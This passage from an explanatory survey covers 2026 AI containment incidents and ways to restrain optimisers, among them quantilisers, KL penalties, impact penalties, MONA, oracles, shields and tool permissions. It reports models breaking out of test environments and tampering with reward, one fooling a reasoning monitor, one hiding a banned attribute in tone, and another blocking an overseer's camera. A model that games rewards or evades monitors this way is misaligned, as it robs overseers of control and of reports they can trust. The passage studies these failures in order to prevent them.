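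Some evidence also suggests that these aims came from training. The experiments on coding agents did not isolate the effect of the training reward, but an experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closer. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn reward by cheating, then tested it in simulated incidents. The model tried to break out of its environment, attacked simulated outside organisations and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

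This makes it plausible that flawed rewards contributed to the real incidents, although another language model simulated every system in the experiment. OpenAI reports a related pattern from a training run that contributed to its research model. Training reinforced attempts to find hidden files and test the environment's limits, and these attempts became more common during the run.

### What has changed since

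The testers have changed both the environments and the models. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, instead of rewarding them only for finishing.

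Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model that is told only that it has no access hasn't been told to stay offline if that turns out to be wrong.

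AISI now requires a positive reason for giving agents internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Its report states that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

A monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But another new set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

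METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. The European Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

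The EU's AI Act may not cover these events, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

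## Can an objective limit how far it is pursued?

Designers can respond to incidents like those of 2026 with better containment, but they can also try to build restraint into the objective, or into the rule for choosing between options, so that the system stops short of extreme measures. Most of the methods that work keep the system close to behaviour people already trust, which makes them soft limits on the policy set even when they are written as a term in the objective. The clearest exception is a training method that gives the system no incentive to influence what happens after its next step.

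### Penalties added one at a time

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty for each bad behaviour once it is discovered. In the story of the AI that had to make people happy, each penalty led the AI to another method, from heroin to cocaine to an advertising campaign. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital page on the "nearest unblocked strategy" continues the story until the patches seem to have worked. The programmers penalise persuasion too, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish. It then becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. The AI had behaved well in the meantime only because its world model and search capacity were too limited to find this option, and both expanded as it improved.

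*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why an AI keeps finding substitutes for banned behaviour. The banned behaviour probably scored highly, since the AI attempted it, and the ban doesn't remove the source of that high score. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in businesses that respond to a new law by doing something very similar that technically complies.

A broader ban would help if designers could state it, but even a simple word can refer to a category that is hard to define. The set of poisonous molecules, for example, has no simple chemical description. The commenter who called such designs doomed concluded that if we can't define what we want, we need a system that does not maximise any explicit definition.

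### Settling for good enough

In the example with four actions, a maximiser takes d. A satisficer accepts any action that reaches a threshold, so with a threshold proxy score of 2 it could take b, c or d. The true values of these actions are 2, 0 and −5, so if it chooses among them at random, the true value averages −1. This is better than the maximiser's −5, but the satisficer still takes the disastrous action a third of the time.

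A satisficer's threshold rules out only options that score too low, so it doesn't remove the danger, which comes from options that score very high. A satisficer also still tends to favour choices that leave more outcomes within reach, as Turner and Tadepalli proved.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, raises another objection. A satisficer might build a maximiser, because handing it the task is a very effective way to reach the threshold.

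### Quantilisers

The announcement introduces a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, that deals with both problems. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantiliser takes it with probability at most

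D(a)/q.

The expected harm from using a quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from sampling an action from the base distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as we don't offset harm against benefits.

MIRI mentions an AI that trades shares and ignores the risk of crashing the market. Suppose it can choose from a million trading plans, each equally likely to come from a human trader. The plans' expected profits are spread evenly between zero and £100,000. The most profitable plan crashes the market, which costs other people £100 million.

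| Rule | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | £50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | £100 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | £99,500 | 1 in 10,000 | £10,000 |
| Maximiser | £100,000 | Certain | £100 million |

The quantiliser picks from the best 10,000 plans. It gets nearly all of the maximiser's profit, and its expected harm is 100 times the traders', compared with a million times for the maximiser. The trade-off would be worse if a few plans were far more profitable than the rest, because a quantiliser would usually miss them.

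Sampling 100 plans from the base distribution and choosing the best has a similar effect. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability of being chosen is at most 100 times its probability under the base distribution.

The quantiliser has the same objective as the maximiser. All the restraint comes from the base distribution, which works like a weighted list of permitted actions. The quantiliser never takes an action with a base probability of zero, and actions that are rare in the base distribution stay fairly rare. It would also be unlikely to build a maximiser, provided people rarely build one.

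The guarantee weakens when the system makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires the same one-in-a-thousand action on two consecutive days. Under the base distribution, the chance of this is 1 in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses afresh each day could have a 1 in 10 chance of taking the action each day, so the chance of disaster could be 1 in 100, or 10,000 times the base rate. Quantilising complete two-day plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but a system that acts for years would have to choose among plans covering all those years.

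MIRI also warns that quantilising can go wrong when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of harm and another 1% do 1,000 units of good, and the score measures neither effect. The harm and good cancel out on average when actions are drawn from the base distribution. But if the harmful actions make up the top 1% by score, the quantiliser does 1,000 units of harm every time.

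*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with faulty proxy scores. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Quantiliser compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
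| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01 |
| Play video pinball without a known trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Carey's quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation in only one. Theory predicted poorly where they would do well, and only pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The quantilisers also learned from only a sample of demonstrations and could imitate them only approximately, so an ideal quantiliser might not share their failure to improve on imitation.

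### The penalty for leaving a base model

Developers of language models use a related method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to earn more of the predicted reward. To keep the new policy π close to the base model π₀, developers typically maximise

E[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀).

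The first term is the expected reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second measures how far the policy has moved. It takes the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) for each output y and averages it over the outputs the new policy produces. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

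*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The base model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output gets the highest reward. The formula gives these results:

| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 (the hack) | Average reward | Average true quality |
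|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (base model) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With a moderate penalty, training mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, which is a real improvement. If the penalty is too weak, the hack becomes the most likely output.

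The penalty is formally part of the objective, but it works as a soft restriction of the policy set. An output that the base model produces k times less often than another must earn β × ln k more reward to become equally likely. With β = 0.1, an output that was a million times rarer needs 1.4 more, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. The penalty therefore discourages rare outputs even if nobody has recognised them as bad. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value, which in effect sets a boundary around the base model. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is still hackable inside that boundary, but the system has less room to exploit it.

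*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward this method can gain and shows how to estimate it from the base model before training. It also finds that generating several outputs and keeping the best comes close to the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. When the reward is a proxy, the true reward falls further below the ideal as the proxy's errors grow and the KL penalty weakens. Combining several reward models can help, but not if they share errors.

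### When rare errors are enormous

Optimising a proxy reward can fail even when the KL divergence from the base model is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that, in this case, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true utility is not heavy-tailed, these policies end up no better than the base model.

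The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the base model but very occasionally produces an output with a gigantic reward. Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in a light-tailed one. Each policy in the table raises the average reward by at least about 10:

| Reward from the hack | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
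|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, larger hacks incur smaller penalties. The first policy makes the hack ten million times more likely than before, but this adds only the logarithm of that number, about 16, multiplied by 1%, to the penalty. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could not do this, because it makes no action more than 100 times as likely.

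Satisficers can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavy tails, options that score above a very high threshold are on average no better than options drawn from the base distribution. But if the errors are independent and light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty allows arbitrarily high true utility, as long as true utility has no upper limit.

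Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice, and the rewards appeared to be light-tailed. A search for unusual text that one model would reward very highly found an output scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33. This output was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could not cover all possible texts, and future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails, such as financial returns.

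Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome either, because real errors are probably not independent of true utility. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against small reward models eventually made the true results worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

Developers can avoid the heavy-tailed problem by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

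### Penalising changes in the states visited

The usual penalty compares what two policies do in a given state, and small differences can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a system that gives insulin to a diabetic patient. Its proxy includes the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than the base policy. Its individual doses look normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

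Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the system visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm. For the two heavy-tailed hacks in the table above, the χ² divergence is about 100,000 and 100 million, so the larger hack now receives a larger penalty.

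They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, and we measure each improvement in standard deviations, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy improvement requires a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

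The method did well in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. The table gives the true reward (in thousands for traffic and insulin). Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
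| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes, but the usual penalty hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic simulation and did slightly worse than it in the insulin task. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble finding. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their method worked over a wider range of strengths, which reduces this problem.

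The restraint still comes from staying near a base policy, which can greatly limit performance. In the pandemic results, a policy trained on the true reward did far better than any policy held near the base.

Penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that take many steps, because each action affects the state the agent faces next.

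### Penalising impact

Impact penalties are based on how an action's effects differ from a baseline, such as doing nothing, so the optimiser needs no model of good behaviour to stay close to. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a robot that could save a little time by walking into a vase. The penalty for breaking the vase outweighs this small gain. But if the robot's task requires breaking eggs, the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

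A method called attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total reward the agent could get for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

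R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

Suppose a delivery robot has three auxiliary goals and could achieve 10 points on each after doing nothing. With λ = 15, each point of change costs it half a point:

| Action | Task reward | Achievable on the three goals | Total change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the vase | 5 | 10, 10, 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
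| Walk through the vase | 6 | 10, 4, 9 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Take the master key first | 8 | 16, 14, 15 | 15 | 0.5 |

The robot walks round the vase. It also leaves the master key alone, although the key would help with every goal, because the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This directly counteracts the tendency to seek power. The result depends on λ. Below about 6, the robot takes the key, and above 150 it does nothing.

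Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that in small grid worlds, agents with randomly chosen auxiliary goals still earned reward for their task and avoided side effects that nobody had listed. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in more complex environments, with modest overhead.

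Here the restraint does come from the objective, since every action remains available and the agent has no trusted behaviour to copy. But the agent has to estimate what it could achieve after each action, so it can miss an impact that its world model leaves out.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language models. The method's estimates are hard to compute for a language-model agent, so five smaller models instead score each possible action, each on a different ethical concern. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a safe baseline action. The penalty's strength, λ, adjusts automatically. If the designer will tolerate violations on 10% of steps, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each safe step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten is a violation.

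They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

Violations fell by about two fifths without reducing reward, but stricter targets reduced it substantially. Another copy of the agent's model detected the violations, so the table would omit any it missed. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate cannot exceed the target if the baseline action is always safe and the controller detects every violation. They acknowledge that controlling an average is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

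The agent's preferences do not change in this version. An outside rule selects from the actions the agent proposes, and as λ grows, the rule leaves the agent with little besides the baseline. So in practice the restraint works more like a filter on the action set than like an objective.

### Short horizons and approval

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so it can teach an agent to take a harmless-looking step now that enables a hack later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges in advance whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

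In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the test-writing step for the code's later success. The model trained this way earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

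In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor detected almost none of this. Under MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the decision.

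The third experiment used a grid world with two boxes, in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both, which is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained over a long horizon blocked the camera, and fully short-sighted ones did not.

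The hacks remained possible under MONA, and the model tried some of them during training in the programming experiment, but the training objective did not reward them. The restraint therefore comes from the objective, much as in Drexler's translation system, which is not rewarded for preparing for later sentences.

The protection from approval disappears if the approval depends on what actually happens. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model that read the rewritten application. The model soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy. So the overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good without waiting to see how well it scores.

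This also limits what the method can achieve. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, made a winning move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the loss of performance seemed greater than the danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described most restrained designs as untested in frontier systems, with this kind of training a notable exception. However, the tests of MONA on language models used only two steps and a fairly small model.

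MONA also does nothing to prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected answer to each test. The agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. A step that consists of writing and running a whole program can contain an entire harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which means restricting what the agent can do in a single action.

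## Can the action set be kept small and the system still be useful?

One way to limit what a system can do is to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge. Stricter designs let the system only answer questions, or only take actions that a checker has approved. These restrictions work well when a few options are enough for the job, or when designers can state exactly what must not happen. But much valuable work needs more variety, and a system can usually combine a varied set of harmless actions into something harmful.

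### Two designs for an oracle

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about one: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it would earn its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one answer it could give would lead its readers to release it. If the oracle maximises reward, it will therefore give such an answer.

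A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no". It would still get more reward by escaping, but no answer on the list would let it escape.

Their counterfactual oracle can write anything, but it gains nothing by influencing its readers:

1. With a small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
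2. After an erasure, an automated system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.

The oracle can earn reward only when its answer is erased unread, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. If the answer is o, the true figure is F, and the reward is −(F − o)², the best answer is the average value of F when the answer is erased.

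Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were erased, but its errors on published predictions never disappeared. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would have done best by predicting 10.5 for this company, because publishing that prediction would have made the profit 10.5.

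The counterfactual oracle therefore suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want the predictions to prove false because people acted on them. But the oracle's reward has to be right in the cases where its answer is erased before anyone reads it. A question such as "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, since the first might then predict what happens after they read the second one's answer.

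The low-bandwidth oracle can handle vaguer questions, because people see the answer and can judge it however they like. For example, to find the most promising research project on a list, they could fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

| | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
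| What the designers restrict | The available answers | What earns reward |
| Length of answers | Short | Any length |
| Suitable for | Choosing among known options, even by subjective standards | Forecasts that a machine can check later |
| Unsuitable for | Open-ended questions, and predictions that can make themselves true | Predicting what happens once people act on the answer |

Both designs rely on more than one limit. Suppose designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could get five bits from each of two oracles. However, two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and if both oracles would gain from an escape, each has a reason to supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each answer checked and rewarded before the next question is asked.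 They also require that a low-bandwidth oracle's reward depend only on its next answer, which is a condition on its objective.

The counterfactual oracle could give a dangerous answer at any time. It is safe only if it maximises the reward its designers wrote, which training does not guarantee, and if it cannot manipulate the automated scoring.

### Free text is a large action set

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but their number matters less than their possible effects, because a message can have any effect its readers can bring about. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observe that even an AI system confined to an isolated computer can act through its human operators. Internet access greatly widens its influence, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole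 job remotely.

What the readers do matters even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of Google Maps, which only displays routes. Many drivers follow these routes, which changes the traffic and sometimes makes driving in an area much worse.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) connects AI advice with economic research on how an informed sender can steer a receiver by choosing what to reveal. The sender needs to communicate very little to do this. Suppose a manager approves a project only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and 30% of projects are safe. Without advice, she approves none. If an adviser recommends exactly the safe ones, she approves 30%. But an adviser rewarded for approvals can recommend all the safe projects and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Half of its recommendations are then safe, which just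 meets her threshold, so she approves 60% of all projects.

This works even if the manager knows the adviser's policy, because following the recommendations still meets her standard. A system limited to "yes" and "no" may be unable to persuade people to release it, but it can still double the number of approvals, including projects she would have rejected if she had known the truth.

### Shielding and its model of the world

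In reinforcement learning, a shield is a checker that blocks any action that could lead to breaking a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, a language for precise statements about sequences of events. Two of their rules are that the level of a water tank must never fall below 1 litre and that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

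A shield must block actions that could lead to a state where no safe action remains, as when a car is already falling off a cliff. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the system and its environment. They find the states from which the system can keep to the rule whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or replace unsafe choices afterwards. Both versions interfere as little as possible, so the learner can pursue its reward freely among the safe actions.

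The guarantee holds during and after training, and it does not depend on how the learner works. A more capable learner cannot get past the shield by searching harder, as long as the shield's model of the environment, which can be simple, allows for everything the real environment might do.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. A shield set for this braking rate lets the car keep its speed until it is 40 metres from the cliff. If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so it reaches the edge at about 14 metres per second even though the shield worked as designed.

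Designers seldom know such figures exactly, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield uses a range of probabilities for each action's possible outcomes and requires the rule to hold, with a chosen probability, even in the worst case within that range. They prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others, and they show how to learn the range from samples. In the example, a shield that allowed for both dry and wet roads would start braking at 80 metres in all weathers. This would take slightly more time, and the shield would still fail on ice if the range did not account for it.

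Shields also need a rule that someone can write as a formula. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's shield could enforce lanes, red lights and speed limits, while the learner works out how to drive smoothly and suit the passenger. A rule such as "do not mislead anyone" has no such formula. A shield for an agent on the web would also need a model of how websites and people respond.

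### Tool permissions

Coding agents often have permission settings, which resemble a shield without the formal model. Users typically let the agent run some commands freely, require approval for others and block the rest.

It is hard to tell what an agent can do from a list of its permitted actions. Suppose a user lets an agent edit a project's files and run the tests. Tests are programs, so unless something else prevents it, the agent can write any program it likes into a test and run it with the user's own access. Together, these two modest-sounding permissions allow more than either does alone.

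A sandbox cuts an agent off from other files and the network. It limits the combined effects of the agent's commands, so nobody has to foresee every combination. But useful work often requires some outside access, such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026. Tight restrictions can also hinder honest work. When coding agents could not see the tests, they cheated less but solved fewer ordinary tasks.

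Requiring a person's approval keeps more actions available, but people make mistakes. If a reviewer catches 95% of dangerous requests and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that the reviewer will miss at least one of 50 such requests. In practice, the catch rate may well fall over time because, as Gwern warns, people check less as they come to trust a system.

Permissions are easier to get right for an agent with a narrow job. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting such agents to actions in their specialised domain, such as driving a car or operating the equipment in a drug-discovery laboratory. A laboratory robot does not need a command line, so its designers can leave it out without making the robot less useful.

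### When restricting choices helps

Economists have studied a similar problem among people. A principal, such as a chief executive, delegates a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to choose well and can only decide which choices to permit. Bengt Holmström set out the classic version in the 1970s. The following example uses its assumptions, as Anesi and Seidmann (2011) describe them in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*.

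The best action for the principal is t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees t, and the agent wants t + 0.2. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and t.

- If the principal ignores the agent and always takes the action 0.5, the average cost is 0.083.
- If the agent chooses freely, every action is 0.2 too high, so the cost is 0.040.
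- If the agent may choose any action up to 0.8, the average cost is 0.029.

With the cap, the agent still takes t + 0.2 when t is below 0.6, for a loss of 0.04 each time. When t is higher, the agent takes 0.8. This is the average of t between 0.6 and 1, so it is the best choice the principal could make knowing only that t is in that range. The average loss there is 0.013. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general condition for the best cap, which in this example puts it at 1 minus the bias, or 0.8.

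| Agent's bias | Cost of always taking 0.5 | Cost of full freedom | Best cap | Cost with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

A cap hardly matters when the agent's aims are close to the principal's. With a bias of 0.4, giving the agent full freedom is worse than not delegating, but the principal can still benefit from the agent's knowledge by setting a cap. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap leaves the agent with no real choice.

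The best permitted set sometimes has gaps. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best set for much more general preferences and shows that an unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise, removing options from the middle can be better. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that dislikes ending without a verdict. When the evidence for murder is unclear, jurors may compromise by convicting on a lesser charge, so judges tell them to convict only if they agree that the defendant committed that particular offence. Ball and Gao find that a gap can also help when the agent has to make an effort to learn t, because removing the action an uninformed agent would choose gives the agent more reason to learn it.

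The designer of an AI system may not know the direction of its bias. If the bias is 0.2 in either direction, permitting everything from 0.2 to 0.8 gives the same average loss of 0.029, because the lower limit never affects an agent that aims too high. A system that aims to do harm is a more serious problem. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how a designer can limit the risk when an AI's goal might be either to help or to harm. In the example, a hostile agent with the same range would always choose the end further from t, for an average loss of 0.323. Delegation would then beat a fixed action of 0.5 only if the chance of hostility were below about 18%.

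Uncertainty about an agent's preferences does not always call for a smaller action set. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, judge each permitted set by its worst case over a range of possible preferences, and find that this uncertainty can justify permitting actions that would never be best for the principal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision only to an agent whose values are nearly perfectly aligned with its own. For a particular set of problems, though, a capable agent with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but less capable one.

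All these results assume that the agent cannot act outside the permitted set. A chief executive can usually rely on a manager to respect a spending cap, or can at least find out afterwards if the manager exceeded it. With a coding agent, the main question is often whether the nominal limit holds.

### Why useful work needs variety

The law of requisite variety, formulated by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, gives a general reason why a small action set limits useful work. If situations differ in what they require, a controller needs enough different responses to match them. A help desk that faces 1,024 equally common problems, each with its own solution, can solve at most 32 of them with 32 standard replies, or about 3%. More intelligence would help it pick the right reply, but it still couldn't solve the other 992 problems.

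The delegation example shows the same effect when the agent wants exactly what the principal wants. If the agent may choose only from k well-placed actions, the average loss is 1/(12k²). This is 0.083 with one action, 0.021 with two and 0.0008 with ten, so in this task ten actions are nearly as good as an unrestricted choice.

Ashby's law is about responses to whole situations, so a system with few actions at each step can still produce great variety over many steps. Ten possible commands allow 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 commands. A short list of commands can therefore support a lot of useful work, but it may restrain the system very little. To keep the effective action set small, designers have to limit what the sequences can do, for example by resetting the system after each task or preventing it from writing programs.

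Some tasks require a system to produce varied outputs but not to act on the world in varied ways. Drexler's translation service must be able to produce an immense range of sentences, but its user needs only the translation. Other tasks, such as repairing a company's software or negotiating a contract, require effects on the world that can go wrong.

### Will tools turn into agents?

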